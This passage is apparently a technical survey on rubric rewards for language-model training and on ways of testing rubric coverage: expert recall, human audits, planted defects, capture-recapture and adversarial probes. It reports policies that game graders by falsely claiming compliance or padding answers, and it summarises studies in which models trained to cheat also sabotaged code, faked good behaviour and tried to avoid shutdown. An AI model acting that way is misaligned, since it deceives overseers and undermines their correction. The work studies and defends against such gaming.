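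Rubric training does not always lengthen answers. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a training run on 402 prompts with detailed instructions and expert-written criteria. The rubric score on the fifth of the prompts set aside for validation rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the answers became 33% shorter. The answers may have shortened because instructions about format and length gave the model less to gain from adding material. But the run lasted only 50 steps and barely changed the model, so it is weak evidence about longer training. *Autorubric* also used the validation prompts to choose which version of the model to report, which may have inflated the result.

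Several groups have seen a cruder trick, in which the policy's output includes claims to the grader that its answer is good. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions and found that it added phrases such as "all instructions are followed". One prompt asked for up to five jokes for a kindergarten class. The model followed each joke with a note in brackets explaining which requirements it met, then added a paragraph on how well the whole set complied. Another test asked for a party invitation with only five exclamation points. A version trained with an ordinary Llama judge counted its own exclamation points and rewrote the invitation over and over.

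This failure combines a verifier error (the judge accepts a false claim of compliance) with an omission (the rubric has no criterion against the clutter). He and colleagues trained a better verifier and added two criteria, one against artefacts such as lengthy self-evaluation and one against answers that break off mid-sentence. They report that this solved the problem, but they give only examples, not how often it occurred before or after. The final model met every criterion on 58.1% of their test prompts, up from 51.4%.

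Their reward was also all or nothing, so an answer that missed any criterion earned zero. The policy could not make up for missing a hard criterion by meeting several easy ones. It still learned to game the grader, so the weighted sum cannot be the only cause of reward hacking.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) found similar claims in a policy trained on RubricHub. The policy increasingly wrote that its answers satisfied the rubric even when they lacked the derivation or explanation the user had requested. After 600 steps, 41.2% of prompts had full marks on all eight of the policy's answers. On those prompts, the rubric score no longer distinguished answers that contained a derivation from answers that only claimed to.

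Moonshot AI's technical report on Kimi K2 (2025) suggests that the company anticipated or encountered the same trick. Kimi K2 graded its own answers using several sets of criteria, including one meant to prevent reward hacking. That set prohibits opening with praise for the user and any sentence explaining why the answer is good. The report warns that the criteria may favour confident answers even when a question is ambiguous, but it does not measure how often either problem occurred.

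In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) at Ant Group trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which quickly learned to exploit particular criteria, especially in early stages that covered only a few abilities. They examined answers with suspiciously high rewards, sorted the tricks into types and wrote another rubric to counter them, which they say made longer training possible. They don't report how often the model hacked the rubrics. The final model averaged 70.5 on seven open-ended benchmarks, up from 65.3.

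The gains in these last reports are not evidence that incomplete rubrics are harmless, because both He et al. and Huang et al. patched their rubrics after seeing them fail, and their published scores come from the patched versions.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracked the decline during training by having the training judge and a stronger judge grade the policy on unfamiliar tasks every 20 steps. The stronger judge's scores rose, then fell. Both judges used the rubric, so the gap between them, like the exploitation rate, can't reveal a missing criterion. The comparison with rubric-free judges is more direct evidence about omissions.

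### Whether gaming spreads to other behaviour

Two studies from 2025 suggest that a model that learns to game its grader can also start to misbehave in more serious ways. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models on about a thousand harmless tasks, such as writing poems, in which the example answers exploited a stated grading method. The models went on to game other graders, and GPT-4.1 also gave unrelated harmful answers and tried to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November, reported a similar effect from reinforcement learning. The researchers taught a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real tasks where the cheats worked. Once it began to cheat, it also became more likely to sabotage code and to fake good behaviour. Telling the model during training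 that cheating was acceptable largely prevented these other behaviours, though the model still cheated. That suggests the harm depends on the model treating its behaviour as forbidden. A policy that pads medical answers without seeing the rubric may not treat padding as forbidden, so the effect could be weaker, but neither study tested this. The risk seems greater for a policy that falsely claims to have met every requirement, because that is closer to deliberate deception.

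## Measuring coverage with reference lists, human audits and planted defects

In those training runs, the omissions became apparent only after the policy had exploited them. Measuring a rubric's coverage before training could reveal them sooner, but researchers use "coverage" in two ways.

Some benchmarks use "coverage" to mean the share of criteria that an answer meets. ResearcherBench, one of the examples in *Autorubric*, tests AI research assistants and defines coverage as the weighted share of criteria met. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, gives no credit until an answer meets a minimum number of criteria. With 30 criteria and a minimum of 10, an answer that meets 9 scores 0, and an answer that meets 20 scores 52%.

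Those scores describe an answer. To find omissions, a developer needs a score that describes the rubric, namely the share of the relevant ways of failing that it penalises:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{number of listed failures that the rubric penalises}}{\text{number of listed failures}}$$

The two kinds of coverage can move in opposite directions. The summary with the invented penalty meets all three criteria of the contract rubric, so it would score 100% coverage on a benchmark, and it does so because the rubric's own coverage is poor.

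Nobody has a complete list of failures, so each way of measuring coverage uses a substitute, and the result is only as good as that substitute.

### Matching an expert's rubric

If an expert has already written a rubric for the task, it can serve as the list. Recall is the share of the expert's criteria that have a match in the rubric under test. Write $R^\star$ for the expert's criteria and $C$ for the criteria under test:

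$$\text{Recall}=\frac{|\{r\in R^\star:\ \text{some } c\in C \text{ states the same requirement as } r\}|}{|R^\star|}$$

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, measured recall on due diligence, the checks that lawyers and other advisers make before a business deal. They used tasks with hand-written rubrics published by the legal AI company Harvey, developing their method on 16 and testing it on four others. Each test task has 5 to 17 documents and 58 to 73 expert criteria. One criterion requires the executive summary to give the contract's total value of $43.2 million.

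A model searched for possible criteria in several ways. It went through the contracts provision by provision, followed each company or person across the documents, checked whether the analysis reflected each stated fact, and also searched freely. It then restored figures and names that the first drafts had left out. This produced 336 to 478 candidates per task, which together matched 87.6% of the expert criteria.

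A rubric of 400 criteria is impractical, partly because each criterion would barely affect the score. Karkehabadi and colleagues therefore ranked the candidates without using the expert rubric. The top 60 matched only 34.9% of the expert criteria. For comparison, they also picked candidates using the expert rubric, which nobody could do for a new task.

| Criteria kept | Recall when chosen without the expert rubric | Recall when chosen with it |
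|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7% | 44.5% |
| 30 | 24.3% | 81.6% |
| 60 | 34.9% | 87.6% |
| 100 | 53.1% | 87.6% |
| 200 | 72.2% | 87.6% |

Sixty well-chosen candidates would have been enough, so most of the loss came from the ranking. It favoured candidates that closely resembled their five nearest neighbours in the pool, in effect the requirements that the model had repeated most often. The top 60 can therefore contain the same requirement several times, while a requirement that came up only once ranks near the bottom. Pruning the pool with a language model didn't help either, because it also discarded useful rare criteria.

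Each new way of searching raised recall by 6 to 10 percentage points, while more output from the existing ones added at most 1.5 points.

These figures depend on what counts as a match. The model that wrote the criteria also judged whether they matched, and no person checked its decisions. Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, make the dependence explicit with a measure of missed criteria. If $s(c_i,\hat c_j)$ is the similarity between human criterion $c_i$ and generated criterion $\hat c_j$, on a scale from 0 to 1, then

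$$\text{Missed@}\tau=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf 1\Big[\max_j s(c_i,\hat c_j)<\tau\Big]$$

This is the share of the $m$ human criteria whose closest generated criterion falls below the threshold $\tau$. Dhole and Agichtein had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model write rubrics for questions that already had human ones, mostly medical questions from HealthBench. With a threshold of 0.2, the model missed 56.4% of the human criteria when given only the question, and 41.2% when also given the human rubrics for similar questions. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 reduces the 41.2% to 2.4%. The measure can compare two ways of writing rubrics, but neither percentage is an estimate of how many failures a rubric lets through.

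A criterion can also match a reference criterion in wording and still have the wrong effect on the score. In one of Dhole and Agichtein's examples, a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit asks what to do if complications arise. The model wrote ten criteria from the question alone, and five of them subtract points for good behaviour. One subtracts 5 points if the answer "avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care". The grader adds up the points of every criterion an answer meets, so an answer that meets all ten gains 17 points and loses 17, for a total of zero. A similarity score that compares only wording can't detect this mistake. It may have been common, since human-written answers averaged −0.035 under rubrics written from the question alone and 0.366 under the physicians' rubrics.

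Even with perfect matching, recall can't reveal a failure that the expert also overlooked. If a lawyer's rubric for contract summaries has no criterion against invented terms, an exact copy of it has a recall of 100%, and a model that generates the missing criterion gets no credit for it. Dhole and Agichtein count every generated criterion without a human match as a "hallucination", which would include a valid criterion that the physicians had missed. Recall also weights all criteria equally. A rubric that matches 19 of an expert's 20 criteria scores 95%, even if the missing one is the only one that penalizes false statements.

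When no expert rubric exists, the reference list can come from the prompt. In *Rubricon* (2026), a model marks each of the prompt's requirements as covered, partly covered or uncovered. This method misses requirements that aren't in the prompt. For example, a firm that asks for a contract summary is unlikely to add that the summary should not invent anything.

### Asking people whether a rubric covers enough

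Human auditors can consider failures that aren't on any list. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used human auditors to check a benchmark with 300 tasks for AI agents and 2,159 rubric items, about seven per task. The tasks range from handling email to consulting on legal questions.

The audit covered 180 tasks whose rubrics rely partly on a judge's opinion. Two senior doctoral students in computer science read each task, its rubric and the evidence available to the grader. They independently answered three yes-or-no questions, then resolved their disagreements by discussion.

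| Question | Service tasks (100) | Image, video and code tasks (50) | Conversations (30) | All (180) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the rubric fit the ability the task should measure? | 95.0% | 92.0% | 96.7% | 94.4% |
| Does it adequately cover the key conditions for success? | 98.0% | 92.0% | 96.7% | 96.1% |
| Can the grader see the evidence that the criteria need? | 98.0% | 94.0% | 100.0% | 97.2% |

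The 96.1% means that 173 of the 180 rubrics passed the second question, not that the rubrics catch 96.1% of failures. The question is about the conditions for success, and a rubric can list all of those without penalising a serious error. The three-criterion contract rubric might well pass, since most readers want a summary to give the fee, the end date and the notice period.

The wording of the question probably affects the answer. When Dixit and Hosseini asked models to look for faults in HealthBench Professional, the models usually reported a missing criterion. The two results come from different rubrics and reviewers, so they don't contradict each other. But an auditor asked whether a rubric is adequate can overlook a gap that an auditor asked to find gaps would report.

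Auditors also need to know the subject. Some of Claw-Eval's conversations are about law, finance and public policy, where a computer scientist may not know which mistakes matter. Reading the rubric first could also make it seem more complete than it is. A stricter audit would have specialists list the ways an answer could fail before they see the rubric, then check whether the rubric covers each one.

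### Planting a defect and watching the score

A developer can also test a rubric by adding a known flaw to a good answer and checking whether the score falls. Programmers have long used this method, called mutation testing, to check their software tests.

Suppose a program charges a fee when a payment is more than 30 days late. A tool plants a fault by changing "more than 30" to "30 or more", then reruns the program's tests. If any test now fails, the tests have caught the fault. The mutation score is the share of planted faults that the tests catch, leaving out changes that don't affect what the program does.

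Now suppose the only tests are a payment 10 days late and a payment 50 days late. Together they run every line of the program, so line coverage is 100%. But both versions of the program give the same results on these tests, so the tests miss the planted fault. Only a payment exactly 30 days late would expose it. Similarly, a rubric criterion can address the right topic without lowering the score of a bad answer.

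In *Mubric*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied mutation testing to rubrics. To collect realistic defects, they took 1,000 tasks, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and had a language model list what was wrong with the rejected one. The model then grouped similar defects and turned them into 201 "mutation operators", which are reusable instructions for when and how to plant a defect. One operator keeps an answer's conclusion but inserts an invalid step into the reasoning.

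For each new task, Mubric then works as follows:

1. One model writes a first rubric from the task description, and another writes a good reference answer.
2. A model chooses operators that suit the task and plants one defect in each copy of the reference answer.
3. A model checks that each defect is present and makes the answer worse, and discards the copies that fail this check.
4. The verifier scores the reference answer and the defective copies, giving 0 to 4 on each criterion and a weighted total from 0 to 100.
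5. For defects that the rubric doesn't penalise enough, a model rewrites a criterion, changes a weight or adds a criterion. The change has to be a general requirement for the task, so it can't refer only to the planted defect.
6. The verifier scores the same copies again, and Mubric keeps the new rubric only if it penalises the defects better.

Write $\Delta S$ for the fall in the total score and $\Delta s_i$ for the fall on criterion $i$. The rubric counts as having detected a defect if

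$$\Delta S\ge 8 \quad\text{or}\quad \max_i \Delta s_i\ge 2$$

The second condition is there because a large drop on one criterion may barely change the total score on a long rubric. If a defect meets neither condition, the verifier scores it three more times and the majority result is final.

### Four defects in a contract summary

The complete and accurate contract summary can serve as the reference answer, with a score of 100. The table shows how four defective copies score under the original three criteria and after adding the criterion "states no term that is absent from the contract" with a weight of 5.

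| Planted defect | Score, three criteria | Detected? | Score, four criteria | Detected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the notice period | 80 | yes | 87 | yes |
| Leaves out the end date | 70 | yes | 80 | yes |
| Invents a late-payment penalty | 100 | no | 67 | yes |
| Adds three paragraphs on a trivial clause | 100 | no | 100 | no |

The repair raises the rubric's coverage of these four defects from 50% to 75%. If the test set had left out the fourth defect, measured coverage would have reached 100%, but the rubric would have been just as weak against padding.

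Training also needs a stricter standard than detection. Suppose the new criterion had a weight of 1. The summary with the invented penalty would lose all 4 points on that criterion, so the rule would count the defect as detected. But as the earlier example with this weight showed, that summary would still outscore the short accurate one, so training would still favour the invention. Mubric compares a defective answer with an otherwise identical one, but training also compares answers with different faults. A developer who plans to train on the rubric should therefore also check that an answer loses more points for a serious defect than it can gain elsewhere.

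A planted defect can survive because the rubric omits a criterion or because the verifier misapplies one. In one of the Mubric examples, the task is to write a recipe for tahini, a sesame paste, and the planted defect is a false claim that toasting the seeds removes all their oil. The defective recipe scored 100 because the first rubric had no criterion for factual accuracy, which is an omission by the perfect-verifier test. After the repair added an accuracy criterion, the score fell to 87.5. In another example, the defective answer calculates 130 × 60 as 78,000. The first rubric already required the arithmetic to be free of major errors, but the verifier gave the answer full marks, and did so again in three repeat scorings. This was a verifier error by the same test, but rewording the criterion to mention intermediate calculations still fixed it, and the score fell to 82.35.

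### How much the planted defects helped

The Mubric study tested the finished rubrics on 703 tasks that each had a better and a worse answer. With results from two verifier models combined, Mubric's rubrics picked the better answer 57.27% of the time, about 7.5 points more than the best of six rival methods (49.78%). The weakest rival scored 33.8% and four others about 40%, so ties apparently counted as errors and guessing would not be expected to score 50%.

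The planted defects account for only part of that lead. With the cheaper of the two verifiers, Mubric's first rubrics, written before any defects were planted, scored 47.9%, compared with about 45% for the best rival. Testing and repair raised this to 51.8%. The repairs used GPT-5.4, a stronger model than the verifier, but its general ability doesn't explain the gain, because accuracy fell to 45.4% when it revised the rubrics without seeing any surviving defects. Accuracy also fell, to 44.2%, when a model invented new defects for each task instead of using the 201 operators, which suggests that realistic defects matter.

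The operators come from answers that people or models rejected in ordinary comparisons, but a policy in training may fail in other ways. Of the 201 operators, 43 mainly affect logical correctness, 31 factual accuracy, 11 readability and only 5 conciseness. In the medical run of Mahmoud and colleagues, conciseness fell further than any other quality. A rubric could therefore pass a test built from these operators and still reward padding. Adding defects seen in a policy's own answers would help, but someone would have to notice them first.

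Step 6 also inflates the detection rate, since the same defects guide the repair and then test it. To estimate coverage fairly, a developer would need to reserve some defects for the final check. The 703 tasks provide a separate check of the method as a whole, but they test whether a rubric can be used to choose between two existing answers. The study did not train a policy on the repaired rubrics.

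### Whether such scores predict real faults

Software researchers have long disputed whether tests that catch many planted faults also catch many real ones. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, describe two earlier studies of mostly human-written tests, one on code coverage and the other on mutation scores (the share of planted faults caught). Both found that much of the apparent link between these measures and fault detection came from size, because a larger set of tests runs more code and catches more faults of every kind. Among sets of the same size, the correlation largely disappeared.

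Zhao and colleagues repeated the work with tests written by 11 language models, some of them run in two modes, for 318 faulty pieces of code from real Java projects. They had the faulty and repaired versions of each piece, and counted a bug as caught if at least one test in a set passed on the repaired version and failed on the faulty one.

Models whose tests had higher mutation scores also caught more real bugs. The correlation was 0.86 and barely changed when every set had ten tests, but it is based on only 13 data points, one for each model and mode. Among sets of tests from a single model, the correlation was weak.

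Line coverage can be even less informative when nearly every set of tests reaches the maximum. *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026) found that line coverage was close to 100% for all sets, while mutation scores varied widely, with a correlation of only 0.11 between the two. Sets with more checks tended to have slightly lower mutation scores. Adding criteria to a rubric may likewise do little to help it catch failures.

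If rubrics behave like tests, planted defects are better for choosing a method of writing rubrics than for certifying a particular rubric. A fair comparison of methods would also keep the number of criteria fixed. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) does the equivalent for software in its main experiments, using the same planted faults and the same number of tests throughout.

Zhao and colleagues also had the models write tests from the faulty code. Code coverage no longer predicted whether the tests would find the bug, and the models often recorded the faulty behaviour as the correct result. Models that derive a rubric from a sample answer can make a similar mistake. If the sample summary contains an invented penalty, the rubric may require every summary to state it, and a planted-defect test that uses the same sample as its reference would not reveal the error.

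### Estimating the gaps nobody has found

So far, each measure has counted failures that someone could name. Biologists can estimate how many fish are in a lake, including the ones they never catch. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If the second batch includes half of the marked fish, it probably contains about half of all the fish in the lake.

Software engineers use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many defects remain in a document. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces it to a 1972 proposal that relied on planted defects. If a tester finds 15 of 20 planted defects, or 75%, and also finds 9 real ones, there are probably about 12 real defects in total. Later researchers objected that planted defects are much easier to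 find than real ones, which makes the estimate too low. Likewise, a rubric that penalises 90% of planted defects may penalise a much smaller share of the failures that a policy produces.

Using two reviewers avoids the need to plant anything. Each one independently lists the gaps in a rubric. If the first finds $n_1$, the second finds $n_2$ and $m$ appear on both lists, the estimated total is

$$\hat N=\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

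Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 gaps and the second finds 10, with 6 in common. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's gaps, so the second reviewer's 10 are probably about half of all the gaps, which puts the total at about 20. Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different gaps, so about 4 remain unseen.

The estimate assumes that the reviewers work independently and that every gap is equally easy to find. Suppose the rubric has ten more gaps that neither reviewer would notice, perhaps because both are lawyers and the gaps concern accounting. The counts would still be 12, 10 and 6, and the estimate would still be 20, but the true total would be 30, with 14 gaps unseen.

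The estimate is also too low if some gaps are merely harder to find than others. Let $\mu$ be the average chance that a reviewer finds a gap, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of that chance from one gap to another. If both reviewers find the same gaps easy and the same gaps hard, each finds about $N\mu$ gaps and they share about $N(\mu^2+\sigma^2)$. The formula then gives roughly

$$\hat N\approx\frac{N}{1+\sigma^2/\mu^2}$$

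Suppose a rubric has 30 gaps, 10 obvious and 20 subtle, and each of two reviewers has a 90% chance of finding an obvious gap and a 15% chance of finding a subtle one. On average, each reviewer finds 12 gaps, and both find the same 8.6, mostly obvious ones. The estimated total is about 17, which suggests that one or two gaps are left to find, although about 15 actually remain.

Briand and colleagues tested the method on eight requirements documents that software professionals at NASA had inspected, each with 15 to 29 known defects. Most of the estimates were too low. The 1995 study *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* reports the same problem and attributes it to assumptions that software inspections don't fully meet. Briand and colleagues found no version of the method accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors.

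They recommend the jackknife, an estimator that allows some defects to be harder to find. In its simplest form, with $k$ reviewers who together find $D$ gaps, of which $f_1$ appear on only one list, it gives

$$\hat N=D+\frac{k-1}{k}f_1$$

In the example with 30 gaps, this raises the estimate from 17 to 19, which is still far too low. For the NASA documents, the jackknife estimate was typically 27% too low with three inspectors and improved with four or more.

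The estimate can also be too high if reviewers specialise in different kinds of failure, because they will find few of the same gaps. The same happens if reviewers report gaps that aren't real, or if they describe one gap in different words and nobody notices, so someone has to check and merge the lists before applying the formula.

Language models could serve as cheap reviewers, but they may miss the same criteria. The due-diligence study allows a rough test, because the expert rubrics give the true total. On two of its tasks, a single request to a model matched 82.9% of the expert criteria, the pool from the longer search matched 89.5%, and the two together matched 93.4%, so they had 79.0% in common. The two-reviewer formula then estimates a total of 93.9% of the expert criteria, only 0.5 percentage points more than the two searches found. In fact, 6.6% were still missing, about 13 times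 as many as the formula suggests. Both searches used the same model, which probably explains why they missed so many of the same criteria.

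## Writing bad answers that pass the rubric

Two reviewers asked what a rubric is missing can overlook the same gap because neither thinks of the failure it allows. A developer can instead ask an attacker to try to write bad answers that still score well, called adversarial probes. Each probe that succeeds is a concrete example of a fault in the grader.

The idea is older than language models. In *Stumping E-Rater* (2001), Powers, Burstein and colleagues tried it on e-rater, an essay-grading program from the Educational Testing Service (ETS). They invited experts in writing, linguistics, testing and software to write essays that would get higher or lower scores than they deserved. NCTE, an American association of English teachers, summarises the results in *Machine Scoring Fails the Test* (2013), a statement opposing machine grading. Human readers agreed with each other to within one point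 92% of the time, while e-rater agreed with them that closely only 65% of the time. Its scores were more often too high than too low. E-rater gave some essays that repeated whole paragraphs a 6, the top score, while people gave them very low scores.

ETS then repaired the grader. *Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014) reports that later versions flag this kind of repetition and send the essay to a human. ETS also evaluated a set of flags, including ones for repetition and unusual length, on essays from its graduate admissions test. The flags caught 96% of the essays that humans had scored 0 on one type of question and 93% on another. Ordinary test-takers wrote those essays, though, so the figures don't show how the repaired grader would do against a second group of people trying to fool it.

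### Attack, confirm, repair

Probing a rubric takes four steps. The attacker reads the task and the rubric, writes the worst answer that still meets every criterion, and says what is wrong with it. The verifier grades the answer to check that it passes. A judge who has not seen the rubric then confirms that the answer is bad. Finally, someone changes the rubric so that the answer loses points, and the attacker tries again.

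A probe starts from the rubric rather than from a list of known flaws, as a planted-defect test does, so it can find failures that nobody has listed. The judge must work without the rubric, because an answer that meets every criterion may look good to someone who has just read the criteria. The judge is also there to prevent the rubric from being wrongly faulted, since the attacker may describe something harmless as a serious defect.

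Here is how four rounds might go with the three-criterion contract rubric:

| Round | What is wrong with the passing summary | Does the judge confirm it? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invents a late-payment penalty | yes | Add "states no term that is absent from the contract" |
| 2 | Leaves out the termination fee | yes | Add "states the termination fee" |
| 3 | Leaves out the supplier's postal address | no, the reader doesn't need it | None |
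| 4 | Opens with three paragraphs on a trivial clause | yes | Add "gives the fee, dates and notice period before anything else" |

Each repair to the rubric removes the attacker's easiest option, so the attacker has to look for another, whereas a single request for "everything wrong with this rubric" doesn't force that search.

### RubricArmor's four conditions

Yang and colleagues automated this loop in RubricArmor, the method that repaired the rubric about Paris. A language model first writes a rubric from the task alone. The same model then serves as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer, and a different model serves as verifier.

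An attack succeeds if it meets two conditions. Write $s(x,y;R)$ for the share of criteria in rubric $R$ that answer $y$ to task $x$ meets, and let $q$ be 1 if the quality judge confirms the defect. Then

$$s(x,y;R)=1 \quad\text{and}\quad q=1$$

The quality judge sees the task, the answer and the alleged defect, but not the criteria or the scores. It decides whether the defect is present and, separately, whether it does substantial harm. If the answer fails a criterion, the attacker can use the verifier's feedback to revise it. The attacker may also give up if it can't find a serious failure that would pass.

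After a successful attack, the repairer makes the smallest change that would catch this failure and similar ones. The new rubric $R'$ replaces the old one if it also meets two conditions:

$$s(x,y;R')<1 \quad\text{and}\quad b=1$$

The first means that the bad answer now fails at least one criterion, and the second means that the reviewer approves the change. The reviewer compares the verifier's verdicts under the old and new rubrics and checks that the answer fails because of the confirmed defect, that the useful criteria are still there, and that the change doesn't rule out other valid answers. The attacker and repairer share a memory of earlier attempts across rounds, so a new repair is less likely to undo an old one. The loop ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted change.

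Under these conditions, an attack counts only if it gets full marks, but GRPO reinforces a bad answer whenever it scores higher than the other answers in its group. If a rubric has five equally weighted criteria, a terrible answer that meets four of them scores 0.8. This counts as a failed attack, but training would still favour that answer over an honest one that meets three.

An attack may succeed because of a verifier error rather than a missing criterion. RubricArmor rewrites the rubric in either case, so the number of successful attacks doesn't measure how many criteria were missing.

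### Why the attacker has to write the answer

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of paired answers in which one answer was known to be better. They measured preference accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score, with half credit for ties, so guessing would give 50%. They also ran two reduced versions of the method, one in which the attacker only described possible defects and one in which it wrote answers that passed the rubric without trying to make them bad.

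| Method | Writes an answer? | Aims for a defect? | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric written directly from the task | no | no | 70.11% |
| Defects described but not written out | no | yes | 71.69% |
| Passing answers without intended defects | yes | no | 72.80% |
| Full RubricArmor | yes | yes | 77.09% |

The two reduced versions gain 1.6 and 2.7 points over direct generation, and the full method gains 7.0, so the two parts work much better together. The best competing method, Zhang and colleagues' rubric refinement, reached 73.97%.

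Describing defects without writing bad answers that show them amounts to asking a model to criticise its own rubric. On one set of difficult chat questions, this lowered accuracy from 74.7% with the unrevised rubrics to 69.1%. Yang and colleagues suggest that repairs based on imagined defects penalise valid answers. Both reduced versions also skip the quality judge's confirmation, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from writing deliberately bad answers and how much from checking them.

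On JudgeBench, a set of questions with objectively right and wrong answers, the average rubric grew only from 4.36 criteria to 4.66, while accuracy rose from 62.1% to 73.6%. Fixing an omission usually means adding a criterion, so most of the repairs prompted by the attacks probably reworded or replaced underspecified or wrong criteria.

Some of this gain may come from working on the problem for longer. The repairer has to put the facts needed for grading into the criteria, so after several rounds the rubric for a mathematics question may contain a correct result that the first draft lacked. The results with other models are consistent with this. When GLM-5.1 wrote the rubrics, its first drafts scored 85.4% on JudgeBench, and the attacks added less than one point. On the difficult chat questions, where there is less to calculate, the attacks added 5.4 points.

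### Training on the repaired rubrics

Preference accuracy measures how often a rubric ranks pairs of answers correctly, but nobody wrote those answers to exploit the rubric. A rubric could rank every pair correctly and still give full marks to a bad answer that a policy finds during training, so training a policy against the rubric is a more relevant test.

Yang and colleagues generated rubrics for 2,000 questions from real chatbot users and trained three small Qwen models on them. They then measured each model's length-adjusted win rate against a reference model on AlpacaEval and its score on a hard subset of HealthBench. Neither the rubrics nor the training used HealthBench's criteria.

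| Policy and test | Before training | Directly written rubrics | Refined rubrics of Zhang and colleagues | RubricArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters, AlpacaEval | 15.6 | 18.2 | 22.8 | 24.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters, AlpacaEval | 28.9 | 30.2 | 31.9 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters, AlpacaEval | 40.0 | 41.7 | 41.9 | 42.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters, HealthBench | 25.2 | 25.4 | 26.1 | 27.2 |
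| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters, HealthBench | 28.9 | 29.6 | 30.0 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters, HealthBench | 35.3 | 36.0 | 36.9 | 37.9 |

RubricArmor had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons on general-purpose tests. The two exceptions were the 7-billion-parameter model's win rates before adjustment for length or style. Zhang and colleagues' refined rubrics narrowly won those but fell behind after the adjustment. Yang and colleagues take this as indirect evidence of less reward hacking, since policies often hack rubrics by writing longer answers. The HealthBench communication scores are consistent with this, as they rose by 2.5 to 3.6 points with RubricArmor's rubrics but changed by between −1.4 and +0.5 with the directly written ones.

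However, the policies had little opportunity to hack, because training lasted only about 47 updates (three passes over 2,000 questions in batches of 128). In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weak verifier, the HealthBench score rose until about step 200 and then fell. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, even the unrepaired rubrics improved the policies on nearly every measure, so there was little damage for the repairs to prevent. The results show that the repaired rubrics are better rewards over a short run, but not whether they would prevent or delay a later decline. Some of the differences are also small, and the paper reports one score per setting without error bars.

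### Four ways of adding criteria

*Rubricon*, from the company Handshake AI, uses bad answers as one of several sources of new criteria. A model writes five draft rubrics, and the pipeline keeps the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's. It then adds criteria in four steps:

1. Gap fill takes useful criteria from the four rejected drafts.
2. Prompt coverage looks for requirements in the prompt that the rubric doesn't yet check.
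3. Negative probing has a model write deliberately bad answers that the rubric may overlook. A reviewer who sees only the task and the answer lists its defects, and any that the rubric misses become new criteria.
4. Completeness probing has a model write a good answer that meets every criterion. A reviewer then lists what an excellent answer would still need, and these points become criteria too.

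Writing deliberately bad answers exposes different gaps in a rubric than sincerely trying to write good ones. A deliberately bad contract summary might include a made-up penalty, which a sincere attempt wouldn't. But the sincere attempt might leave out the termination fee because no criterion required it.

The study measured the effect of each step by having eight models answer each task and ranking their answers twice, once with the generated rubric and once with one written by human experts. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The figures are averages over four benchmarks in fields such as finance, law and health.

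| After this step | Criteria per rubric | Correlation with the experts' ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Best of five drafts | 20.6 | 0.364 |
| Gap fill | 23.9 | 0.362 |
| Prompt coverage | 24.6 | 0.362 |
| Negative probing | 28.3 | 0.388 |
| Completeness probing | 31.0 | 0.395 |
| Pruning | 26.7 | 0.408 |

Gap fill and prompt coverage added four criteria per rubric and improved nothing on average. Negative probing added a similar number and gave the largest gain of any step. Most of that gain came from the finance and law tasks of one benchmark, where the correlation rose from 0.417 to 0.471. The steps always ran in the same order, so an earlier step might have done better if it had run later. Still, collecting more criteria seems to be a poor substitute for negative probing. Pooling all five drafts gave rubrics of 103 criteria and a correlation of 0.402, while a second round of adding and pruning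 gave rubrics of 32 criteria and a correlation of 0.428.

RubricArmor repairs a rubric only after the verifier has given a bad answer full marks, and then grades the answer again. *Rubricon* describes neither check for its negative probing, so some of the new criteria may address defects that the old rubric would have caught anyway. Its pipeline relies on pruning to remove criteria that don't help.

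### Pruning, and what it removes

The pruning rule uses the strong–weak edge, which is the share of the strong model's answers that meet a criterion minus the share of the weak model's answers that do. Write $Y_s$ and $Y_w$ for the two sets of answers and $\bar v(c,y)$ for the share of repeated verdicts in which the verifier says that answer $y$ meets criterion $c$. The edge is

$$e(c)=\frac{1}{|Y_s|}\sum_{y\in Y_s}\bar v(c,y)-\frac{1}{|Y_w|}\sum_{y\in Y_w}\bar v(c,y)$$

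The study used five answers from GPT-5.1 and three from a small Llama model, and the verifier judged each answer three times. A criterion's edge is GPT-5.1's pass rate minus Llama's. If the verifier passes GPT-5.1's answers in 12 of 15 verdicts and Llama's in 3 of 9, the edge is 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47. The pipeline deletes a criterion if its edge is below −0.10, which means the weak model does better on it. It also deletes a criterion if a model judges that an evasive or weak answer could meet it.

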